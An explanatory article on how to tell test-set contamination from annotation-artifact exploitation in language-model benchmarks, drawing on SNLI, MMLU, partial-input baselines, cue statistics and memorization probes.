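# Telling test-set contamination from annotation-artifact exploitation in language benchmarks

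## Contamination and annotation artifacts: two reasons a score can mislead

A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on very large collections of it, and people then use it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Each question, together with its correct answer and any answer options, is called an item, and a model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and readers take them as measures of an ability, such as commonsense reasoning or medical knowledge.

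A model can score well on a benchmark without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The test items may have been in its training data, which is test-set contamination. Or the items may contain annotation artifacts, which are regularities left by the way people wrote or labelled the items that predict the correct answer without the intended skill. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who both get 92% in an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. A third student could also get 92% by noticing that this examiner's longest option is usually the right one.

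### What the items look like and how they go wrong

Benchmark makers usually divide their items into a training split, which a model may learn from, and a test split, reserved for scoring. Many add a development split for making adjustments before the final test. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, divided the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) into 550,152 items for training and 10,000 each for development and test.

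Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of saying whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. SNLI's premises are mostly captions of Flickr photographs. About 2,500 paid online workers read the captions without seeing the photographs and wrote three new captions for each, one definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). For example, one premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock." For the neutral one, a worker wrote that the woman is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family". The contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The three labels are about equally common, so guessing gives roughly 33% accuracy.

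A multiple-choice item has a question and several options, often four, one of which is correct. The model answers with a letter, and guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) uses an example about recycling in which the correct option is a soda can and the wrong ones are styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine.

Contamination arises because developers collect training text from the web, where benchmark makers publish their test splits. Separating training and test splits does not protect against a developer who downloads both. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes: crawlers pick up the benchmark's own files; blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups reproduce its problems; developers fine-tune (train further) on question-and-answer collections that resemble it; and some practitioners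 deliberately add test items to raise their leaderboard scores. When Balepur and colleagues searched the web for items from twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they found 47% of their sample from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and none from HellaSwag, a test of commonsense. An item's presence on the web is only a proxy for its presence in a given model's training data, which most developers do not disclose.

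Some researchers define contamination more broadly. Angulo and colleagues also count cases where the model has read the document behind an item, has learned the template used to write a new item, or looks up the answer during the test. A learned template is close to an artifact, and the line between them is hard to draw. The narrower definition, the presence of test items or close equivalents in the training data, is the one to contrast with artifacts.

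Artifacts arise because people who write many items quickly fall into habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, illustrate three of these habits with the bamboo-sticks item. To write a true sentence, the worker left out the people's sexes and replaced the exact count with "at least three people". To write a merely possible one, the worker added a purpose, and to write a false one, a "not". Some habits probably came from the instructions, in which Bowman and colleagues gave a sentence about animals outdoors as an example of a true caption for a picture of two running dogs. "Animal" and "outdoors" became typical words of entailed hypotheses. Length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. A simple text classifier labels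 about two thirds of the test split correctly without seeing the premises.

### Memory attaches to items, a cue to the way of writing

Suppose the bamboo-sticks contradiction is in the test split, and two models that cannot do inference are tested on it. The recalling model was trained on the item and its label, so it reproduces the answer "contradiction". The cue-reading model was not trained on the item, but it has learned from other SNLI items that "not" in a hypothesis usually goes with "contradiction", so it gives the same answer. A model that can do inference would work out that a woman selling sticks takes money for them, and would also answer "contradiction".

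Now a worker writes a new item under the old instructions. The premise is a caption about a boy feeding ducks by a pond, and the hypothesis is "The boy is not giving the ducks anything." The recalling model has to guess because it has never seen this item. The cue-reading model uses the "not" and is right again. The central difference between the two problems is that memorization helps only on items the model has seen, whereas an artifact comes from how the whole set was made and also helps on new items from the same source. Gururangan and colleagues make the related point that an artifact does not make any single item wrong. A contradiction that contains "not" can be a sound item, and the problem is that so many contradictions in the set contain the word.

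Two experiments show that models can learn cues from training items and use them on items they have not trained on. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to choose among answer options with the question removed, then tested it on held-out items. On MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with ten options per question, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing and 23% for the same model without this training. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only model on the public training split of a chest X-ray benchmark with the X-rays deleted, then ran it on the test split. It beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Memorized test items are a very unlikely explanation, since the model was released a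 year before the benchmark.

Papers do not always distinguish the two. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) trained a small model to turn English requests into database queries. In both training and testing, they left out the schema, which gives the names of each database's table and columns. The model still got 93.5% of these names right on unseen requests. They call this memorization. But the test requests were new to the model, so it must have learned a regularity of the data set, and testing it on fresh requests from the same generator would not have revealed this.

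The distinction matters in practice because the two problems have different remedies. New items fix contamination, but fixing an artifact requires writing the items differently, with other instructions, other sources of wrong options, or negation deliberately balanced across the labels. If someone mistakes an artifact for contamination and commissions a new test set under the old instructions, the score will stay the same, which will look like proof of ability.

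Contamination and annotation artifacts can vary independently, as MMLU and its successor MMLU-Pro show. MMLU is an older exam benchmark with four options per question, and MMLU-Pro adds wrong options written by a language model. Balepur and colleagues found 45% of sampled MMLU items online, compared with 24% of MMLU-Pro items. Yet the options-only classifier of Chandak and colleagues scored 39% on MMLU, 14 points above guessing, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, 31 points above guessing. Deleting items that contain an artifact does not always solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that after removing every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mostly in the other two classes and becomes a new cue.

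Contamination and annotation artifacts can both contribute to the same score, so an auditor needs two quantities, each in percentage points. The exposure effect is the part of the score due to training on the test items. The artifact effect is the part due to cues in the items.

### What each explanation predicts

In each test, auditors change something about the items and measure the effect on the score. A partial-input baseline is the score when each item lacks an essential part, such as the premise in NLI (a hypothesis-only baseline) or the question in multiple choice (a choices-only baseline). A matched fresh set contains items that the model cannot have seen, written by people following the original procedure and matched to the old items in difficulty. The table shows what to expect if a single explanation accounted for the whole score.

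| Test | The model recalls the items | The model reads a cue | The model has the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Partial input, original items | Above chance, if the remaining part is enough to trigger recall | Above chance, if the cue lies in the remaining part | Near chance, unless the remaining part allows a fair inference |
| (b) Partial input, fresh items from the same source | Chance | Above chance, about as in (a) | As in (a) |
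| (c) Full input, matched fresh items | Falls to chance | Holds | Holds |
| (d) Original items with edits that change the answer | Gives the old answer; the score falls | Gives the old answer if the cue survives the edit; the score falls | Gives the new answer; the score holds |
| (e) Paraphrases that keep the answer | Falls if recall depends on exact wording, holds otherwise | Holds if the cue survives, falls otherwise | Holds |
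| (f) Completing an item from its opening words | Often succeeds, sometimes word for word | Fails, apart from lucky guesses | Fails, apart from lucky guesses |

The tests on fresh items (rows b and c) and the completion test (row f) distinguish memorization from the use of cues. However, a model could use either cues or real skill to score well on fresh items with full input (row c), so that score has to be read together with the result in row (b).

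Completion tests need some care with SNLI because its premises were already public as captions before the benchmark used them. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) compared SNLI with the training text of two models they had trained themselves. Large parts of the benchmark shared eight-word sequences with that text, but the overlap brought almost no gain in score. They suspect the premises are the reason. A model that can finish the sentence about the woman on the loading dock may only have been trained on Flickr captions. If it is given that premise and the words "A woman is not", and continues with "taking money for any of her sticks", it is much more likely to have been trained on the SNLI item itself.

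Paraphrase gives weak evidence in both directions. If we reword the hypothesis as "A woman is refusing payment for all her sticks", the label is still "contradiction" but the "not" is gone, so the cue-reading model may fail as readily as the recalling one. Rewording also shifts scores for reasons unrelated to memory or cues. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reworded questions from the 2WikiMQA reading benchmark. Qwen3-8B's exact-match score fell from 0.83 to 0.50, which they take as a sign of memorization, but Phi-4's rose from 0.63 to 0.80 on the same questions. Neither memory nor a cue would explain a rise of that size.

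### Two results that fit both explanations

Contamination can produce success on partial input, row (a), just as an artifact can. Suppose we hide the bamboo-sticks premise. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" is an unusual sentence, so a model that has stored the item can find its label from that sentence alone. The cue-reading model also answers "contradiction", because of the "not". Their answers are the same, so we can't tell the two models apart on this item, however many old items like it we test. *LIME* (2024), a benchmark of questions about images, attributes success without the picture either to text that already contains the answer or to questions the model saw in training.

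Researchers have interpreted the same kind of result in opposite ways. Fang and colleagues removed the documents from reading-comprehension items and found that GPT-4o still matched the expected answer exactly on 41% of HotpotQA questions. They concluded that models had memorized parts of the benchmark. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark with images, reports above-chance scores without the images and attributes them to ordinary exam technique: eliminating options, knowing the subject, and sometimes guessing. Some models claimed to remember items, and a check against the original exam source confirmed the claim for 56 items. Excluding those 56 changed mean accuracy by 0.06%. Fang and colleagues' conclusion has no such support, and HotpotQA's questions concern facts from Wikipedia, which a model can know without having seen the benchmark.

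Some tests separate the two more directly. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four open models on three multiple-choice benchmarks with the questions removed. In 11 of 12 combinations, the models beat the baseline of always choosing the most frequent letter. To check whether memorization explained this, they restored the questions and made the options useless by replacing all four with the correct answer, leaving them blank, or removing them. Only a model that had memorized the correct letter could do well, and the models beat the baseline only once, and barely. This counts against exact recall in those models, but the test would miss a model that had memorized the answer's text without its letter or had seen the options in a different order.

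Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much a model gains from cues that run through a test set. They trained a text-only model on four fifths of the set, scored it on the remaining fifth, and rotated until they had covered every item. They then subtracted the score of the same model without this training. On VSI-Bench, a set of template-generated questions about videos, the training added 17.9 points without the videos. On MMMU, a college-level benchmark with images, it added nothing, although GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Success on MMMU without images therefore probably owes little to such cues. Brown and colleagues credit knowledge from earlier training, but this could be knowledge of the subject or of the test items themselves, and their method does not distinguish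 the two.

A fall in score on edited items, row (d), is just as ambiguous. A contrast set consists of test items with small edits that change the correct answer. For example, the bamboo-sticks premise can be edited to say "giving away" instead of "selling". The hypothesis that she is not taking money for her sticks now follows, so the label changes to "entailment". The recalling model still answers "contradiction" because the edited item is nearly identical to the one it memorised. The cue-reading model also answers "contradiction" because the hypothesis still contains "not". Both models give the same wrong answer, so inspecting the errors does not distinguish them.

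Fang and colleagues ran a version of this test as well. They rewrote HotpotQA questions to contradict the originals, left the documents unchanged, and counted how often a model still gave the old answer. Claude 3 Haiku did so on 40% of them. They again interpreted this as memorization, but the documents still contain the old answer, so a model that skims the question and picks the most prominent name would give it too. Also, of the eight models that took both tests, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did best on HotpotQA without the documents but were the least likely to repeat the old answer. If both tests measured memory of the benchmark, one would expect the same models to stand out on both.

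Running both tests on new items as well helps separate the two kinds of model. With the premise hidden, a model that recalls test items drops to chance on new items, while a model that reads annotation cues does not. When new items are edited, the recalling model has no memorized answer to repeat, while the cue-reading model makes the same kind of errors as it did on edited old items. Testing intact and edited versions of both old and new items gives four scores, and the differences between them are more informative than any single score.

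### Other explanations an auditor must keep open

A leaked item or a cue shows that a shortcut was available, but the model may have answered correctly without it because it has the ability being tested. For leaked items, *Data Contamination* (Magar and Schwartz, 2022) distinguishes memorization, which is storing an item, from exploitation, which is using what was stored to answer it at test time. Magar and Schwartz trained models on text that included part of a labelled test set, compared results on seen and unseen items, and found that a model can store items without scoring better on them. For cues, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took items whose label a partial-input model could guess and edited the context so that the label changed. Models given the full input still used the context, even against a strong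 cue.

Comparing scores on leaked and unleaked items has a similar weakness, since the two groups may differ in difficulty. In the 2026 audit by Balepur and colleagues, ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU items found online and 75% on the rest. On questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, the averages were 74% on the items found online and 79% on the rest.

A model may also draw a legitimate inference from the part of the item it can see. Given only the choices soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, it could pick the can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow cue. It could also notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer it. Balepur and colleagues therefore asked models to guess the missing question, and counted a success as a shortcut only when the guess did not match the original. On TruthfulQA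 this cut the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. The correction may be too generous, because they also found 47% of TruthfulQA online, and a model that has memorized an item will reproduce its question well without inferring it.

The answer key may also be wrong. In SNLI, five people judged each of the roughly 57,000 items that Bowman and colleagues checked. For 6.8% of these items, the majority overruled the label the item's author had intended, and for another 2%, no label received three votes. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 supposed errors of a large model on MNLI, a sister benchmark of SNLI, and found some room for interpretation in every one. Language models also introduce errors when they write the incorrect options for a benchmark. One MMLU-Pro item asks how an element's atomic number changes, gives "zero" as the answer, and lists "does not change" among the incorrect options.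 Such errors lower the score of a model that reasons well but not of one that has memorized the answer key, so agreement with plainly wrong answers is a reason to suspect contamination.

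## Testing whether part of an item gives away the answer

The simplest test for an annotation artifact is to hide an essential part of every item and count how often a model still answers correctly. It requires only the benchmark's own files, so it makes sense to run it first. However, both high and low scores are easy to misread.

### Running a partial-input baseline

The auditor first chooses which part of each item to withhold: the premise in NLI, the question in multiple choice, or the passage in reading comprehension. A person who sees only the rest should have little basis for working out the answer.

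The auditor next chooses whether to train a small classifier on the shortened items or prompt the model under audit with them. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) set out the steps for a classifier in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The auditor cuts the same part from every training and test item, trains a new model from scratch on the shortened training items, and scores it on the shortened test items. The classifier was not trained on the test split, so unless the two splits share items, any score above guessing comes from regularities in the benchmark rather than recall. If the benchmark has no training split, the auditor can train the classifier on a random half of the test set and score it on the other half, as Chandak and colleagues did.

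Prompting the model under audit with part of each item is quicker than training a classifier and needs no training items. But other things besides cues can raise the model's score, such as knowledge of the subject and memory of the items. Running both tests is worthwhile if time allows. If the prompted model does much better than a well-trained classifier, cues in the items probably don't explain all of its success.

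The right baseline for this score is the majority-class rate, which is what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a hypothesis-only classifier that scored 85% on Add-One RTE, a two-label benchmark about adjectives. But 85% of the test items carry the same label, so always giving that label would score just as well. For multiple-choice benchmarks, the equivalent baseline is the score from always picking the most frequent correct letter. On small benchmarks, a score can also exceed the baseline by chance. With 200 four-option items, random guessing averages 25% with a standard error of about 3 points, so a score of 30% is not enough to show a cue.

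### The first results, on natural language inference

Early work used simple classifiers. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, which treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, on SNLI's hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the test items correctly, against a majority-class rate of 34.3%. They repeated the test on MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with premises from several genres. There, fastText scored 53.9% on the test set from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on the test set from other genres, against majority-class rates of about 35%. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results, so the finding does not depend on fastText.

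"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" ranks the words in SNLI hypotheses by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word occurs with a label than it would if the two were unrelated. Generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment. Modifiers and superlatives ("tall", "sad", "favorite") are associated with neutral hypotheses, because they add a detail that the premise leaves open. The words associated with contradiction include "nobody" and "no", but also "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs described in the premises show dogs. None of the five strongest words for contradiction occurs in more than 3.2% of contradictions, so the hypothesis-only classifier's 67% accuracy comes from many weak cues.

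Gururangan and colleagues then called the test items that fastText labelled correctly "easy" and the rest "hard", and retrained three leading NLI models with full input. The best model, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts, but these scores support only a weaker claim. A model that used only the same cues as fastText would score zero on the hard items, because fastText got them all wrong. DIIN's 72.7% must therefore come from the premise, or from cues that fastText could not pick up.

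It also helps to count the items that the partial-input model gets right and the full-input model gets wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies language models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong, reports such losses alongside gains. On SNLI, fastText missed 33% of items. DIIN got 72.7% of those right, a gain of about 24 points, but it missed 6.6% of the items that fastText had right, a loss of about 4 points. The net gain is DIIN's 19.5-point lead over fastText.

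Poliak and colleagues ran the hypothesis-only test on ten NLI datasets with a stronger classifier, a neural network that reads the words in order. The table lists the datasets by size. Scores are percentages on the test split, except for MultiNLI, which uses the development split.

| Dataset | How the makers obtained it | Items | Majority class | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote hypotheses to order | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 |
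| MultiNLI | People wrote hypotheses to order | 425,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SPR | Automatic conversion from another task | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| FN+ | Automatic conversion from another task | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| JOCI | People judged ready-made pairs | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| SciTail | People judged ready-made pairs | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| SICK | People judged ready-made pairs | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
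| MPE | People judged ready-made pairs | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Add-One RTE | People judged ready-made pairs | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | Automatic conversion from another task | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The classifier beat the majority class on six datasets, by the widest margin where people wrote the hypotheses on request. Automatically generated sentences can also contain cues. SPR's sentences came from templates, and the hypothesis-only classifier beat the best published full-input model on that dataset, which scored 80.6%. In FN+, software replaced single words with paraphrases, and the bad replacements often produced broken English such as "That is the way the system creations". A reader can tell that this sentence is "not entailed" without seeing the premise.

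Poliak and colleagues saw no clear trend by how the datasets were built, but dataset size may matter more. The four datasets on which the classifier gained nothing are the four smallest, and on all four it gave every item the majority label. A classifier needs enough examples to learn a cue, so the lack of gain may reflect too little training data rather than items free of such cues.

### Testing a single cue

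PMI has a practical flaw: a word that occurs once, in a contradiction, gets a very high value. Analysts therefore add smoothing or an arbitrary minimum count. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced this with a standard significance test. For a word that occurs n times, let p be the share of those occurrences that carry a given label, and let p₀ be the share expected if the word had no connection with the label. Then

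z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

gives the distance between the two shares in standard errors. In SNLI, with three balanced labels, p₀ is 1/3.

Suppose a word occurs in 400 hypotheses, of which 240 are contradictions. Then p is 0.6, which is 0.267 above 1/3. The standard error is √(0.222/400), or 0.0236, so z is about 11.3. An auditor who tests thousands of words will find some high z values by chance, so the threshold has to rise with the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words and divided their 1% significance level by that number (a Bonferroni correction), which puts the threshold near z = 5. The word in the example is well above that. If it had occurred only 20 times, with 12 contradictions, p would still be 0.6 but z would be about 2.5, too low for the auditor to call the word a cue.

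A high z is evidence that a cue exists, but not that it is useful. A word that occurs 40,000 times, 36% of them in items labeled contradiction, also has a z of about 11.3, yet guessing "contradiction" whenever it occurs gains less than 3 points over chance on those items. Auditors should therefore report p and n beside z. The formula also treats occurrences as independent, so it understates the uncertainty if a handful of workers with the same habit wrote most of the 240 contradictions.

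The test found far more cues in SNLI than PMI had, including very common words. "For" and "to" had the highest z for neutral, and "there" the highest for entailment. To check whether a model trained on SNLI had learned such cues, Gardner and colleagues gave it single-word inputs. Its average probability for the matching label was higher for high-z words than for low-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. This shows that the model learned the associations, but not how much they affect its score, since real items contain more than one word.

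Their theory also explains why collecting more items does not reduce the bias. Suppose that two labels are equally common, and that a writer who sees a certain word in an item with the "wrong" label discards the item with probability r and tries again. The share of the word's occurrences with the "right" label approaches 1/(2 − r), which is one half if r is zero and two thirds if the writer discards half of such items. More items from the same writers do not change this share, but they make any difference from one half easier to detect.

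The test assumes that in a language-understanding task no single word should carry any information about the label, which is debatable. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" should therefore not predict a positive film review. Many people would call that correlation legitimate, and Gururangan and colleagues note that "animal" is indeed a more general term for "dog". An auditor can use the test without settling this. A word with a high z is one that a model could exploit, but someone still has to judge whether exploiting it would be cheating.

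### Answering multiple-choice items without the question

Newer benchmarks are mostly multiple choice, and cues to the answer are common in them too. Chandak and colleagues' choices-only classifiers reached 83% accuracy on the second version of TruthfulQA, where guessing gives 50%. On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark written with the help of language models, they reached 34%, where guessing gives 10%. On a replica of MMLU for which a language model wrote both the questions and the options, they reached 61%, compared with 39% on MMLU.

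Other researchers had found that models prompted without the question could answer up to 70% of HellaSwag items, and they built GoldenSwag, a filtered subset on which such models scored lower. Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag. The filter had removed cues that models could use when prompted, but left many that a classifier could learn. All these figures are lower bounds, since any one classifier may miss cues that a better one would find.

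Choices-only prompting can also produce alarming scores for other reasons, such as guessing. In the 2026 audit by Balepur and colleagues, 88% of PIQA items were answerable from the options alone, compared with 84% for HellaSwag, 49% for MMLU and 27% for SuperGPQA. But PIQA has only two options per item, so guessing alone would get half of them right. The audit also compared full-input accuracy on the items answerable from the options alone with accuracy on the rest. The figures were 83% and 50% on TruthfulQA, but 75% and 76% on AQUA, a set of algebra problems, so answering from the options did not go with a higher score there.

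### Is it memory? Three prompts and what they miss

A trained classifier can't show why a particular model succeeds without the question. *Artifacts or Abduction*, by Balepur and colleagues, is the most direct attempt so far to separate the use of cues from memorization. The team tested Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 on ARC (school science questions), MMLU and HellaSwag. Each prompt began with 5 to 25 solved examples in the same shortened format. With only the answer choices, the models beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases. The largest gain was 33 points, by Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style are a likely cue.

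Their three memory prompts, described earlier, show the question but make the options useless, so only a memorized answer letter can help. They gave invalid answers, such as "E", a score of 0.25, the expected score for a random guess, so that unfamiliar formatting would not lower the overall score. Even so, the models almost never beat the baseline.

This is good evidence against the model having memorized whole items with their answer letters. It doesn't rule out the two other kinds of memory already mentioned, and both are plausible. A model could learn an answer's text without its letter from a revision website that prints no letters. Balepur and colleagues mention that a developer might deliberately use reordered options.

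The memory prompts can also miss recall that is triggered by the options. They show the question and hide the options or make them useless, whereas the choices-only prompt shows only the options. A model could have memorized which option is correct in a distinctive set of four. It would then pass the choices-only test from memory but fail all three memory prompts.

The test could also miss light contamination. A model that has memorized the answer letters for 5% of the items and guesses the rest would score about 29% instead of 25%. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, that difference is less than three standard errors, which is too small to meet the significance level of 0.00005 that Balepur and colleagues required.

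An auditor can partly address this by withholding the options and grading the text of the answer. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) did this with current models on three medical exam benchmarks, using another language model to judge whether each written answer matched the key. Mean accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. If the question alone is enough to trigger recall, a model that had memorized the answer's text should still produce it without the options, so memorized answers could account for at most about half of the items. The true share may be far lower, because many correct answers will come from medical knowledge. Part of the drop is also unrelated to memorization, since some exam questions make little sense without their options.

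### Is it the options, or a good guess at the question?

After finding no sign of exact recall, Balepur and colleagues asked in *Artifacts or Abduction* how the models had succeeded. One possibility is that some options look right or wrong on their own. For example, a model might distrust any option containing "always". They showed the models one option at a time, asked whether it was true or false, and converted the verdicts into a score. A model that accepted the correct option and one other scored 0.5, the chance of picking correctly between them. It scored 0 if it rejected the correct option and accepted another, and 0.25 if it rejected all four.

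On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower when they saw one option at a time than when they saw all four together, so they were comparing options, for instance by picking the odd one out. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 scored higher with one option at a time, which suggests that individual endings contain clues to whether they are correct.

The remaining possibility was that models infer the missing question, which the paper calls abductive question inference. To test this, the model wrote a question to fit the four options, then answered it. As a control, it also answered a question drawn at random from the benchmark. It scored higher with its own question in 11 of 12 cases. On ARC and MMLU, this two-step method did about as well as plain choices-only prompting, but the items the two methods got right only partly overlapped. Their agreement averaged 0.32 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance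 and 1 is perfect.

They also read a sample of the questions Llama 2 inferred on ARC. In the 50 sampled cases where the model chose the correct option, 43 of its questions were answerable from the options, and 42% of those 43 (about 18) meant the same as the original question. In the 50 cases where it chose a wrong option, none of the answerable questions matched the original's meaning. None of the matching questions repeated the original's wording, which is evidence against verbatim memorization. Guessing the question therefore explains some of the successes, and cues or other reasoning must explain the rest.

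### Reasoning models

Recent models that write out their reasoning before answering offer another source of evidence. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested twelve models on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, giving them either the full item or only the answer choices, with and without written reasoning. All twelve beat guessing when they saw only the choices, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning raised accuracy significantly in 25 of the 36 model-dataset combinations with full items but in only 15 with choices only, and longer reasoning added little. This suggests that a fair number of the choices-only successes do not depend on elaborate deduction.

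The researchers sorted 180 choices-only reasoning traces from ARC by strategy. The models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false statements, noted what options had in common and guessed the question. They also used shallow cues, which predicted failure. For example, one model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if its answer was correct, compared with 9% if its answer was wrong.

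One of the shallow successes shows how such evidence can help repair an item. The question asked which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model incorrectly chose the glass bottle.

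Reasoning traces are weaker evidence than they seem. These traces passed three checks, including one in which GPT-5 predicted the chosen option from the trace with over 90% accuracy, but that shows only that the trace agrees with the answer. A model that had memorized the item could also output the right question, worded as a guess, and the researchers say they cannot rule out leakage.

Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a better check of this on 2026 models. They showed each model only the answer options of medical exam items and asked it for the hidden question. A judge model then decided whether the generated question tested the same knowledge as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of items, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%, and the weakest model on 9.3%. They offer the success rate as a proxy for memorization but caution that a model may also infer a question from distinctive options.

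Their own controls suggest that the models inferred the questions rather than remembered them. Two independent runs of Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 accepted reconstructions. Both runs rated 107 of them as inferable from the options and textbook knowledge, and neither found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This check is weak evidence, because the prompt had told the models to write a minimal question without inventing patient details. A completion test on the same benchmarks also found no sign of verbatim memory.

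The models scored higher on items they could reconstruct (88.4%) than on items they could not (81.0%). This gap seems to reflect easier questions rather than a benefit of exposure, because when Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, those that had reconstructed it were no more likely to answer it correctly. An auditor who took the 26.8% as a contamination rate would be badly wrong.

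### Why a low score does not clear a benchmark

A partial-input baseline can detect only cues that lie in the part it keeps. Feng and colleagues illustrated this with an altered version of SNLI, putting one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The code word A in the premise with B in the hypothesis meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. They arranged the other combinations so that no single code word favoured any label. A hypothesis-only or premise-only classifier therefore gains nothing from the codes, while a full-input model can use them to score 100% without understanding a sentence.

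Real benchmarks contain milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on SNLI's hypotheses and got 70.1%. When they added only the premise's last noun, the score rose to 74.6%, so the classifier solved 15% of the items it had missed with the hypothesis alone. In one of them the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera". The label is contradiction, apparently because children in front of cameras are usually smiling. Gururangan and colleagues had found another cue of this type, which no hypothesis-only test can detect. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

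Low scores can also come from a weak classifier. SWAG, a commonsense benchmark, chose its wrong options to defeat a set of partial-input classifiers, but BERT, a stronger model that appeared soon afterwards, solved it easily with full input. Something similar happened with GoldenSwag. Anyone reporting a clean result should therefore state the classifier used, the number of training items and which part of the item was withheld.

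### Why a high score does not convict a model

If a classifier given only part of each item can predict the answer, that part contains a cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes this result as predictive information in the dataset used to train the classifier. The result does not show whether a model given the full input relies on that information.

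Srikanth and Rudinger compare a model that could exploit artifacts to a student who could cheat but may have learned the subject anyway. They trained one RoBERTa model on only the hypotheses in SNLI, which scored 70%, and another on the full items, which scored 91%. When they edited premises to change the correct label, the full-input model gave the new label 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six possible label changes.

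The sixth was the change from neutral to entailment, where the model was right only 42% of the time. Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, which their own figures contradict. The model clearly uses the premise, but less well for some label changes than for others. These results also concern only one small model trained on SNLI. Their conclusion is still sound. A strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a full-input model might be ignoring context, but proving that it does requires other tests, such as editing one side of a pair.

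Large pretrained models complicate this test because they can label an item correctly by knowing that its hypothesis is true. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, showed three models each hypothesis in an NLI set without its premise and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the verb phrase of every premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not entail that he is a politician from Texas. The models wrongly answered "entailment" about twice as often when they had judged the hypothesis true on its own (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B).

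This habit can raise or lower a score, depending on the items. McKenna and colleagues divided the original set by whether each item's label agreed with the habit. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the items that agreed and 10.8 on the rest.

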